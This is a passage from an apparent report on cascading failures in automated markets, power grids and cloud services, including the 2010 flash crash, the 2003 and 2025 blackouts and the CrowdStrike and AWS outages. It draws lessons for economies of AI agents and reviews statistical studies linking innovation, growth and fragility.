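The market was already under strain from the European debt crisis. By 2.30 p.m. in New York, the value of orders waiting to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly 6 billion dollars that morning to 2.65 billion. At 2.32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined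 manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Fast traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. They do not normally hold more than 3,000 or 4,000, so between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the fund's program for buyers. The price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

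The program's rule made a feedback loop possible. If each contract it sold led to v contracts of trading in the next minute, as traders passed it on, the program would sell 0.09v more, so its sales could sustain themselves once v exceeded about 11. This is the same arithmetic as the spreading ratio R, with volume in place of failures. The program responded only to volume, which was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb because trading was heavy even with hardly any real buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect.

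By then, waiting buy orders were worth about 58 million dollars, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is triggered when waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range, 6 index points for this contract, or just over half a per cent. During the halt, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

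The fund's program was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 and sold the other 40,000 or so by 2.51, while prices were rising. The order's size alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, because buyers were also leaving the market before the halt and returning after it.

#### How the crash reached individual shares

Arbitrage traders carried the fall from futures to shares. They bought the cheap E-mini while selling the matching shares or funds, which normally keeps the two markets in line. As share prices dropped, many market makers' programs paused automatically, as designed. Staff at each firm had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether their computers could keep up, and whether exchanges would later cancel trades and leave the firm with half a position. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, and many others withdrew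 completely.

Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had no genuine buyers left. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", absurd placeholder prices that market makers posted because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares traded for a penny and others for 100,000 dollars. The futures exchange's halt had stopped and restarted buying and selling together, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept coming.

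More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. Most securities were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m., and the Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points, closed down 348. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that about a trillion dollars of market value disappeared for a few minutes.

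#### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues assign fast traders less blame for the crash than popular accounts do. They compared second-by-second changes in fast traders' holdings with changes in prices, during the crash and on the three previous days, and found that the relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling. The combined holdings of fast traders and slower short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, so even before the crash these traders could not have absorbed an order of 75,000.

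Fast traders can still do harm by trading as usual when everyone else needs something different. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version is more cautious about causes because holdings and prices affect each other. As in the accidents that Dulac and colleagues describe, the sell program, the fast traders and the firms' automatic pauses all did what their builders intended.

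In April 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in the U.K., of helping to create the conditions for the crash. He had placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept, a practice called spoofing, to make other traders believe that a wave of selling was coming. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts the penalties at more than 38 million dollars.

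Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined trading by the millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions and the way the fund carried out its sale, much as the regulators had in 2010. Their view can be reconciled with Sarao's admission, because an order can add to an imbalance without being enough to cause a crash. The admission was also part of a settlement, so it is weak evidence of how much difference his orders made.

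Others dispute the sell program's role. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders to sell immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers and did not chase prices down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who used data on the program's trades to find that about half of its sell orders were of this immediate kind. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken during the crash. If so, buyers who normally move between the two markets could not help, and some of the damage came from too little connection between them.

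The effect of the five-second halt is also uncertain. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credits it with giving traders time to return. The timing fits, but a single halt is not enough to establish what prices would have done without it. Comparisons across many circuit breakers are better evidence.

Speed, connection and similarity all contributed to the damage on 6 May. The sale was too fast for long-term investors to respond, arbitrage spread the fall to shares, and similar safety rules led many traders to withdraw from the share market. The fund's earlier, slower sale is the best indication that speed was essential to the fall in the futures market, although conditions were calmer during that sale and the fund's programs also took price into account.

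### Three other failures

Other episodes separate the causes better, because in each of them one cause dominates.

| Episode | How long the worst lasted | Who was hit | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | About 5 minutes in futures, 20 in shares | Most of the American share market | A halt and returning buyers |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | One firm, with price swings in dozens of shares | Staff stopped the faulty system |
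| Quant funds, August 2007 | About four days | Funds with similar share portfolios | Forced selling eased |
| Crypto liquidations, 10 October 2025 | About an hour | Borrowers on many crypto exchanges | Fewer positions left to close, and returning buyers |

#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers in its order system but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server started running the old function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped this function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

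Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old function to run on those servers too. A faster repair would not have helped until staff had correctly identified the fault.

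The speed of Knight's trading caused the damage, which hardly spread to other firms. Its trades moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5 per cent, but its losses from buying too high and selling too low became other traders' profits. No other firm's program failed because Knight's had, so the spreading ratio R was well below 1. Knight needed 400 million dollars from outside investors within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

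#### The quant funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules suffered large losses while the wider market seemed fairly calm. The S&P 500 rose on the 7th and the 8th. These funds buy some shares and bet against others, so a general rise or fall should hardly affect them. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that one large fund had sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the shares they had bet against. Those funds then lost money and began selling too.

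Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of this type, which buys shares that have recently done worse than the rest and bets against those that have done better. It lost nearly 7 per cent in three days and made back almost 6 per cent on the fourth, Friday 10 August. That rebound suggests forced selling, because bad news about the companies would have lowered their prices for longer. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo found signs that the selling had begun in July, and that market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August, which made the losses worse.

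The damage occurred because the funds were similar. They were connected only through the prices of the shares they had in common, and they did not need to communicate or react within milliseconds. The episode was slow enough that managers had time to meet about it. Kohli's simulated savings agents sold together in much the same way because they shared risk rules.

The events of August 2007 also come closest to showing a direct link between innovation and fragility. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 per cent in 2007, probably because more funds had adopted similar strategies and competed away the profit. To earn the same return on its own capital as before, a fund would have had to borrow enough to hold positions about ten times as large. The spread of a successful method therefore made funds more alike and gave them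 a reason to borrow more. But the funds were imitating an old discovery, and there is no sign that the borrowing led to new ones.

#### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and many traders had bought with borrowed money. If a trader puts up 10 dollars and borrows 90 to buy 100 dollars' worth of bitcoin, a 10 per cent fall wipes out the trader's own money, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price further, which may trigger the sale of another borrower's bitcoin.

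CoinGlass, a company that collects data from crypto exchanges, counted more than $19 billion in positions that were forcibly closed within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The money lost was much smaller than the total size of these positions. The count is probably too low, because CoinGlass said that Binance, the largest exchange, reported only one closure a second.

When forced sales could not cover the losses, some exchanges closed the positions of traders on the winning side. This protects the exchange, but it can hurt careful traders and lead to more selling on other exchanges. A market maker might own bitcoin on one exchange and hold an equal bet against it on another, so that a fall in the price costs it nothing. If the second exchange closes the bet, the market maker's bitcoin is no longer protected, and it may have to sell the bitcoin on the first exchange while the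 price is falling.

On Binance, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents, but it stayed close to a dollar on other exchanges. Binance had valued some traders' collateral at its own market prices, so traders who had pledged USDe could lose their positions because of a shortage of buyers on that one exchange. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. It also said that the worst of the general crash came about 15 minutes before USDe's steep fall. If its timings are right, the faulty valuation added to the damage but did not start the crash.

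Most of the harm came from links through collateral, and automatic selling left people little time to add money. Part of the fall was justified because the news was real, and nobody has established how much came from forced sales. The effect outside crypto was small. American shares had already fallen that Friday because of the trade dispute, and they rose on the Monday. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, the boundary between this market and the rest of the economy was not very permeable, at least to a shock of this size.

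### What quick recoveries can prove

An optimist could conclude from this record that fast systems break briefly and recover on their own. Automated markets have had several frightening failures, but the worst of each was over within minutes, hours or days. On 6 May 2010, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2.40 and 3 p.m. were sold within 10 per cent of their earlier prices.

This argument has some merit, because the 2010 recovery had an identifiable cause. Investors who were not trading through fast programs had money and a rough idea of what the shares were worth, so they bought once they had time to check that the low prices were real. Buyers like these work against a cascade in any market that has them.

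The sample is biased, however. A crash is called a flash crash only if prices recover, so a list of flash crashes excludes lasting collapses by definition. The record is also short. Suppose lasting collapses of an automated market happen at random, on average h times a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−hn), which is about 5 per cent when hn equals 3. Twenty years without a collapse therefore rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, only rates above 3/20, or 0.15 a year. This record could not exclude a rate of one collapse a decade, which most people would find unacceptable.

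Fortunate timing also limited the damage from the 2010 crash, which happened more than an hour before the market closed. If it had begun at 3.55, the market would have closed before prices had the 15 minutes of trading they needed to recover. Funds and lenders would then have used closing prices far below what buyers were willing to pay to value portfolios and demand more collateral overnight. It is unclear whether this would have caused a wider crisis.

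Traders can be left with losses even after prices recover. A saver whose automatic order sold a share at half its value on 6 May could not have the sale cancelled, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price. A fund that closed its positions on Thursday 9 August 2007 missed Friday's rebound. The crypto traders whose positions exchanges had closed gained nothing when prices rose again. Some of the recoveries also depended on rescuers. Goldman Sachs and other investors put 3 billion dollars into one of Goldman's damaged funds on the Monday after the 2007 losses, and Knight would probably have failed without new money. If all the agents in an economy lost money at once, there might be no one left to rescue them.

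Markets have had further scares since 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues mention the sudden swings in American government bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". Aquilina and colleagues note that a backlog of messages on exchange computers may have contributed to that episode. An exchange has to process orders for each security one at a time, so a burst of activity can slow down the computers that everyone relies on for prices.

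### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The clearest lesson for AI agents is that programs with different owners can cause a crash together through prices and trading volume, even if they send one another no messages and work as designed. Similar safety rules are another danger. A rule to stop buying whenever something looks wrong may make each firm safer on an ordinary day, but if thousands of firms give it to their agents, they may all be worse off on a bad day because the agents stop buying at the same time.

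Knight's experience probably applies to firms that run large groups of agents. One outdated copy of the software among eight was enough to cause the fault, and staff made it worse because they blamed the wrong version. A faulty copy could be even harder to find among AI agents, because their behaviour depends on instructions and past messages as well as code.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on the agents' capabilities. Tomašev and colleagues call trading algorithms far simpler than the AI agents they have in mind. The fund's program in 2010 had one rule about volume and could not detect that the price was collapsing. A general-purpose agent might detect a collapse and stop, which would have helped that day. It might also invent a reason to continue, or stop at the same moment as every other agent built on its model. Trading programs also have only a few possible actions, such as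 buying, selling and cancelling. An agent that can write software or sign contracts can affect others in many more ways, which its designers will find harder to list in advance.

Share and futures markets also have central institutions that an open economy of agents would lack. The London exchange recorded every message at one point with one clock, so researchers could reconstruct races lasting millionths of a second. The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini because the contract traded nowhere else. The crypto market in October 2025 is a better guide to what happens without such institutions. The same coins traded on many exchanges, each with its own rules for closing positions, and no authority could halt them all. AI agents on the open internet would be even more scattered, and they might leave no common record of who reacted to whom.

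Exchanges can also undo mistakes. After the crash of 6 May 2010 they cancelled thousands of trades in an evening, and after Knight's trading error they cancelled trades in only six stocks, leaving most of the loss with the firm that had caused it. During the 2010 crash, traders feared that their purchases would later be cancelled, which gave them another reason to stay out of the market. In response, regulators made the rules for cancelling trades more predictable. But exchanges can reverse a trade only because it is still an entry in a few connected accounts. An AI agent can usually cancel a room booking, but it cannot undo shipping the wrong medicine or publishing a customer's private records.

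## Accident reports from power grids and cloud computing

The parts of a power grid or cloud service often cannot work at all without one another, which is also true of an autonomous economy but not of markets. A grid operator also cannot undo a blackout the way an exchange can sometimes cancel a bad trade. Automatic equipment makes most of the decisions needed within seconds. Engineers usually publish a detailed timeline after a large failure, so readers can trace how it spread from one part to the next.

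### The silent alarm of 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know its alarms had stopped working.

Shortly after 2.14 p.m., the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event. The rest of the monitoring system kept collecting accurate readings, and nothing was set up to warn that the alarms had stopped. At 2.41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the main server by 3.08. The alarms still weren't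 working after the restart, but the staff did not check them with the control room.

Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. The first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. When a line disconnects, its power immediately takes other routes, so each loss added to the load on the remaining lines.

Other companies noticed some of this. A neighbouring utility phoned at 2.32 about a brief fault on one line, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report because his own screens showed nothing. The regional coordinator, whose job was to watch the wider grid, did not learn until after the blackout that the first line had gone out of service. FirstEnergy's emergency limit on the power that Sammis-Star, a crucial line, could carry was also about 22 per cent higher than the limit its neighbour and the coordinators used.

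Smaller lines began to overload, sag and fail at 3.39. At 4.05 and 57 seconds, Sammis-Star disconnected too, although it had touched nothing. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, measured a very high current and a low voltage. A distant short circuit produces the same readings, so the relay disconnected the line, as it was designed to do.

The Task Force treats this as the turning point. It concluded from simulations that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand would have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually affected 61,800 megawatts. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand, and its operators did not try to do it manually. Similar relays then disconnected other overloaded lines across Ohio and Michigan. Within seven minutes of the loss of Sammis-Star, more than 508 generating units had shut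 down, too quickly for any operator to intervene.

The operators had an hour between the loss of the first line and the turning point, but they did not know that anything was wrong. Loose coupling is supposed to give people a chance to intervene, but they cannot use it if they do not notice a slow failure.

The cascade stopped partly because surges weaken with distance and partly because dense, high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. It had travelled mainly through areas with few lines, which fits the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that dense links absorb moderate shocks. The north-east's separation from the rest of the grid also kept the cascade from spreading further, but it left the north-east short of power because the region had been relying on imports. Most of New England kept its supply because it had enough generation of its own and automatic equipment that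 quickly cut off some customers.

### How protection emptied the Iberian grid

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 for a different reason. Grid operators have to match supply to demand and also keep voltage within limits. Voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Power stations and large coils called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page report. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

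From 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when the grid needed more absorption, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57, a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid also lost the reactive power that this generation had been absorbing, and the voltage rose again. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and others producing 928 megawatts followed within about two seconds. By 12:33:24, the last link to France had disconnected and Spain and Portugal had lost power.

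Each disconnection protected some equipment but raised the voltage further for everything still running. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or disconnected instantly during spikes that might have passed. Others followed the rules but had hardly any margin, because Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same voltage. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

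Emergency systems in both countries automatically cut off customers, as planned. But their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall, and not for a fast rise in voltage. Because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, cutting off customers may have raised it further at first.

The case suggests that faster automation is sometimes safer. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12.32. Staff had to switch reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. The panel wants grid operators to automate the switching. Generators disconnected too fast for staff to keep up, and whether R is above 1 likewise depends on how quickly damage occurs relative to repair.

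The links to other countries disconnected automatically, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe apart from a small area of France. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling these links would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Several Spanish regions failed to restart by themselves and had to draw power from neighbouring areas, and supplies from France and Morocco over the existing links helped to rebuild the grid. Phone failures at some generating and distribution companies slowed the work, an example of the kind of dependence between networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled.

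### One file on 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 came from a single update rather than a chain of events. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, "as part of regular operations", the company released a file meant to gather data on possible new methods of attack. The file went to customers' Windows computers everywhere at once, without a trial on a smaller group. The software and the file were set up for different numbers of inputs, which crashed the computers. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings.

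Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The disruption was much wider than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, so a regulator could not have recognised the danger by counting computers.

No crashed computer caused another to crash. The failures were correlated rather than cascading, so barriers between customers would not have helped. Differences in operating system did help, because computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms.

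The file spread automatically, but according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to fix each computer by hand unless they could find a way to automate the job. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online after five days and about 99 per cent after ten. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the ten-day figure amounts to a full recovery.

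This accident also comes closest to showing a tradeoff with innovation. The file was part of a new way to detect attacks, and a defence against new attacks is more useful if it arrives quickly. It is much less clear that the file had to reach every customer at the same time.

### Two programs and one address record

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 is the closest of the four accidents to a failure between agents. AWS rents computing to other companies, and many of its services use an AWS database called DynamoDB. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address system, which returns the numerical addresses of computers that can answer. The set of computers changes constantly, so AWS had software to keep the DNS record up to date.

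AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains how that software worked. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which computers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could carry on. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

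Late on 19 October, two Enactors got in each other's way. With invented plan numbers, the sequence went like this:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 10, checks that it is newer than plan 9, and begins updating a list of addresses. It runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. The second Enactor picks up plan 50 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. The second Enactor starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
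4. The first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main regional address. Its check is long out of date, but it does not check again, and it replaces plan 50 with plan 10.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so old. Plan 10 is now the plan in use, so the address record is left empty.

DynamoDB's computers were still there, but programs could not find them through that address. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not fix the error. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

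Each Enactor followed its instructions, and neither would have done harm alone. They interfered with each other through a record that both could change, without exchanging any wrong messages. Two hotel agents could do the same if one checked that a room was free, paused, and then overwrote a booking that the other had made in the meantime. AWS had added the extra Enactors for safety. With only one, no Enactor could have overtaken another, but there would have been no spare if it broke down.

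The risk comes from one agent falling behind while the others keep going, so speed by itself was not the problem either. Suppose updates arrive at random, λ per minute on average, and an agent waits t minutes between checking a record and changing it. The chance that its check is out of date by then is 1 − e^(−λt). At one update a minute, this is about 2 per cent after a second, 63 per cent after a minute and 99 per cent after five minutes. If everything runs twice as fast, λ doubles, t halves and the chance stays the same. AI agents may be prone to falling behind, because one that stops to reason or to wait for a person's approval could act on a check that is minutes or hours old.

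#### The outage after the repair

Restoring DynamoDB did not end the outage. AWS uses another system to manage the physical servers on which customers run their software. This system needs DynamoDB to renew its claim on each server every few minutes, and during the outage these claims gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts expired before they could finish and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it, and it took them until 5.28 a.m. to clear it by limiting new work and restarting machines.

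The backlog then moved to the system that gives new servers their network settings, so some servers went into service before their settings had arrived. AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, run health checks and remove any equipment that fails. Healthy equipment now failed one check, was removed, then passed the next and returned to service. This extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more working capacity. At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched the failover off, and the connection errors stopped.

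The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, more than four-fifths of it after engineers had repaired the address record. A firm that judges its agents only by how quickly they correct the first error would overlook most of the disruption in an accident like this one.

### Protection and hidden dependence

| Accident | First error | How it spread | Time to spread | Time to restore | What stopped it |
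|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Stalled alarms, then lines touching trees | Overloaded lines disconnected | An hour in Ohio, then 7 minutes | Up to 4 days in parts of the US, longer in Ontario | Distance, dense networks and separation |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Rising voltage with too little control | Generators disconnected to protect themselves | Under 90 seconds | Up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Separation from the rest of Europe |
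| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update file | One supplier sent it to every customer | As soon as computers loaded the file | About 97% in 5 days, 99% in 10 | Correcting the file, then repairs to each machine |
| AWS, 2025 | An empty address record | Dependent services, then backlogs | At once for DynamoDB, nearly 6 hours for load balancers | 2.6 hours for DynamoDB, 14.5 for most services | Engineers limiting work and switching off automation |

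In all four accidents, equipment or software installed for protection or reliability helped spread the failure. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled program, relays cut off lines that had no fault, Spanish generators disconnected when the grid most needed them, and AWS's health checks removed healthy equipment. CrowdStrike's product was itself security software. The market makers whose programs paused on 6 May 2010 did much the same as the Spanish generators.

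Most of these devices could not distinguish a fault in the equipment they protected from stress in the wider system. Disconnecting is the right response to a fault, but it is often the wrong one when the whole system is under stress. A payment agent that freezes any account with unusual activity would have the same problem on a day when every account looked unusual. More information might help the agent, but it would not have removed the generator owners' reason to put their own equipment first.

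The failures also exposed connections that people did not know about or had not thought through. Some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries in any region because a defect made their login depend on a service in Virginia. AWS's customer support centre moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system kept responding with invalid information. This is a worrying precedent because AI agents may be more likely to give a wrong answer than no answer.

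AWS does not seem to have found all these connections through experience. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of DynamoDB that also disrupted other services in the same part of the United States. AWS therefore knew that its services depended on the database, but it apparently had not tested what would happen when so many of them tried to recover together. Unlike AWS, a firm whose agents deal with strangers' agents could not inspect every system involved.

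### The faults that went nowhere

The same reports contain a good deal of evidence that redundancy and isolation work, including several faults that did not black out the north-east. On the day of the 2003 blackout, another Ohio utility lost a major line to a tree at 2.02 p.m., with no significant effect on the flow of power through FirstEnergy's grid. At 2.27 one of FirstEnergy's own lines touched a tree and reconnected itself. According to a company executive, a line that helped to start the blackout had been out of service six times in 2001, for up to 34 minutes. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before.

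In the AWS outage, virtual servers that were already running kept working. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies were no longer in sync with those in Virginia. Grid engineers also plan for the loss of any single large component, a standard called N-1. In the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a major line, and ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) attributes the growing overloads to a second problem, an unexpected drop in generation that followed.

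Reports like these can't show how often such systems fail, because organisations mostly write them about failures that spread. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an issue has a broad and significant effect on customers, and ENTSO-E's expert panels have a legal mandate to investigate major incidents. Suppose protective relays act 10,000 times, isolate the fault 9,999 times and spread it once. Investigators would report only on the one failure, and would correctly conclude that a relay spread it. A reader of that report alone might think relays are dangerous, even though they spread the fault only once in 10,000 operations. To judge whether the relays were worth having, the reader would also need to know how many of the other 9,999 faults would have spread without them.

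The accounts have other weaknesses. AWS and CrowdStrike investigated their own failures, and both had reason to reassure customers. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the investigating panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies, and that some data was still missing when the panel published its first report. When the Task Force reported on the 2003 cascade, it had simulated events only up to 4:10:40 p.m., and it describes its explanations of later events as its best hypotheses. The order of events is therefore more certain than any claim about what would have prevented them.

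## Statistical studies of faster change, growth and failure

Judging whether speed causes failure requires counting the fast systems that kept working and the slow ones that failed, as well as the fast ones that failed. Statistical studies can do this by comparing many countries, firms or teams. Few measure both the gains from speed and the failures in the same data, and those that do mostly concern banks or software.

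### Innovative banks and fragile banks

A column on VoxEU describes two views of financial innovation. One is that new financial products raise growth by spreading risk and directing money to better uses. The other is that they helped cause the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 by feeding a credit boom and making risky securities look safe.

Beck, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Financial innovation*, found support for both views in data from 32 countries between 1996 and 2010. They measured innovation broadly by financial firms' spending on research and development, and also looked at specific new products. Where there was more innovation, banks grew faster but were more fragile and did worse in the crisis. Innovation was also associated with faster economic growth in countries and industries with good growth opportunities.

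Studies like this commonly measure a bank's fragility by comparing its buffer against losses with the usual swings in its profits. Suppose a bank earns 1 per cent of its assets a year, has capital worth 9 per cent of them, and its earnings have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Earnings would have to fall five standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital. If the standard deviation doubled to 4 points, a fall of two and a half standard deviations would be enough.

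The main doubt is whether innovation caused the fragility, because countries were not randomly assigned their levels of innovation. A boom, for example, could lead banks both to spend more on research and to take more risk. The link was stronger in countries with restrictive regulation, which suggests that some innovations were ways around the rules. Such products could weaken a bank even if it introduced them slowly. The 32 countries also went through largely the same crisis, so they provide far fewer than 32 separate tests of how innovative banks cope with a shock.

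### Countries that grow fast and crash

*Systemic Crises and Growth* (Ranciere, Tornell and Westermann, 2005) compared growth across many countries between 1960 and 2000. Countries that had occasional financial crises grew faster on average than those with stable finances.

Ranciere and colleagues measure crises by the skewness of credit growth, which separates rare crashes from ordinary ups and downs. Suppose credit in one country grows by 10 per cent in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 30 per cent in the tenth. In another country it alternates between growing by 18 per cent and shrinking by 6 per cent. Both average 6 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 12 points, the usual measure of volatility. Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, is about −2.7 in the first country and zero in the second. The researchers found that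 economic growth was faster in countries with rare crashes (more negative skewness) and slower in those with constant turbulence (higher variance).

They attribute this to the difficulty of enforcing contracts. Where lenders cannot be sure of being repaid, firms can borrow and invest little. If banks and firms all take the same risk, they can expect a government rescue if it goes wrong, so lending and investment rise. In this theory, the shared risk that speeds up growth also makes the crash systemic. This is close to the tradeoff claim, but it depends on weak courts and expected rescues, which an economy of agents may or may not have.

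*Systemic Crisis and Growth Revisited* repeats the analysis with one more decade of data, including the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The main result disappears, as does the contrast between Thailand and India that had illustrated it. The link survives only in countries where contracts are hard to enforce. Forty years of data from many countries had not been enough to settle the average cost of rare crises.

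Crises also do lasting damage, because growth resumes from a lower level. Textbook models instead assume that output returns to its old path after a recession. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found no significant rebound after financial crises, although countries did recover part of the output they lost in civil wars. By 2017 they had concluded that recessions of all kinds leave permanent losses on average. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), their summary of this work, put the persistent loss at 5 per cent of output for a balance-of-payments crisis and 10 per cent for a banking crisis, in a sample of 190 countries.

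These losses are consistent with the finding that crisis-prone countries grew faster, because risk-taking could add more output than the crises destroy. A permanent loss of 10 per cent every 20 years lowers growth by about 0.53 percentage points a year (−ln 0.9 divided by 20). If the crises come every ten years, it lowers growth by about 1.05 points. A country that gains more than this from taking risks still grows faster on average, though the people who lose their jobs in the crisis may not be the ones who gained from the boom.

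Growth in these studies means growth in output, which can rise without innovation, as when a country builds more houses of a kind it already knows how to build. It is therefore weak evidence about innovation speed. Beck and colleagues come closer to measuring innovation by using firms' research spending, but spending is an input and a poor measure of whether the research produced good results.

### Why fast software teams seemed safer

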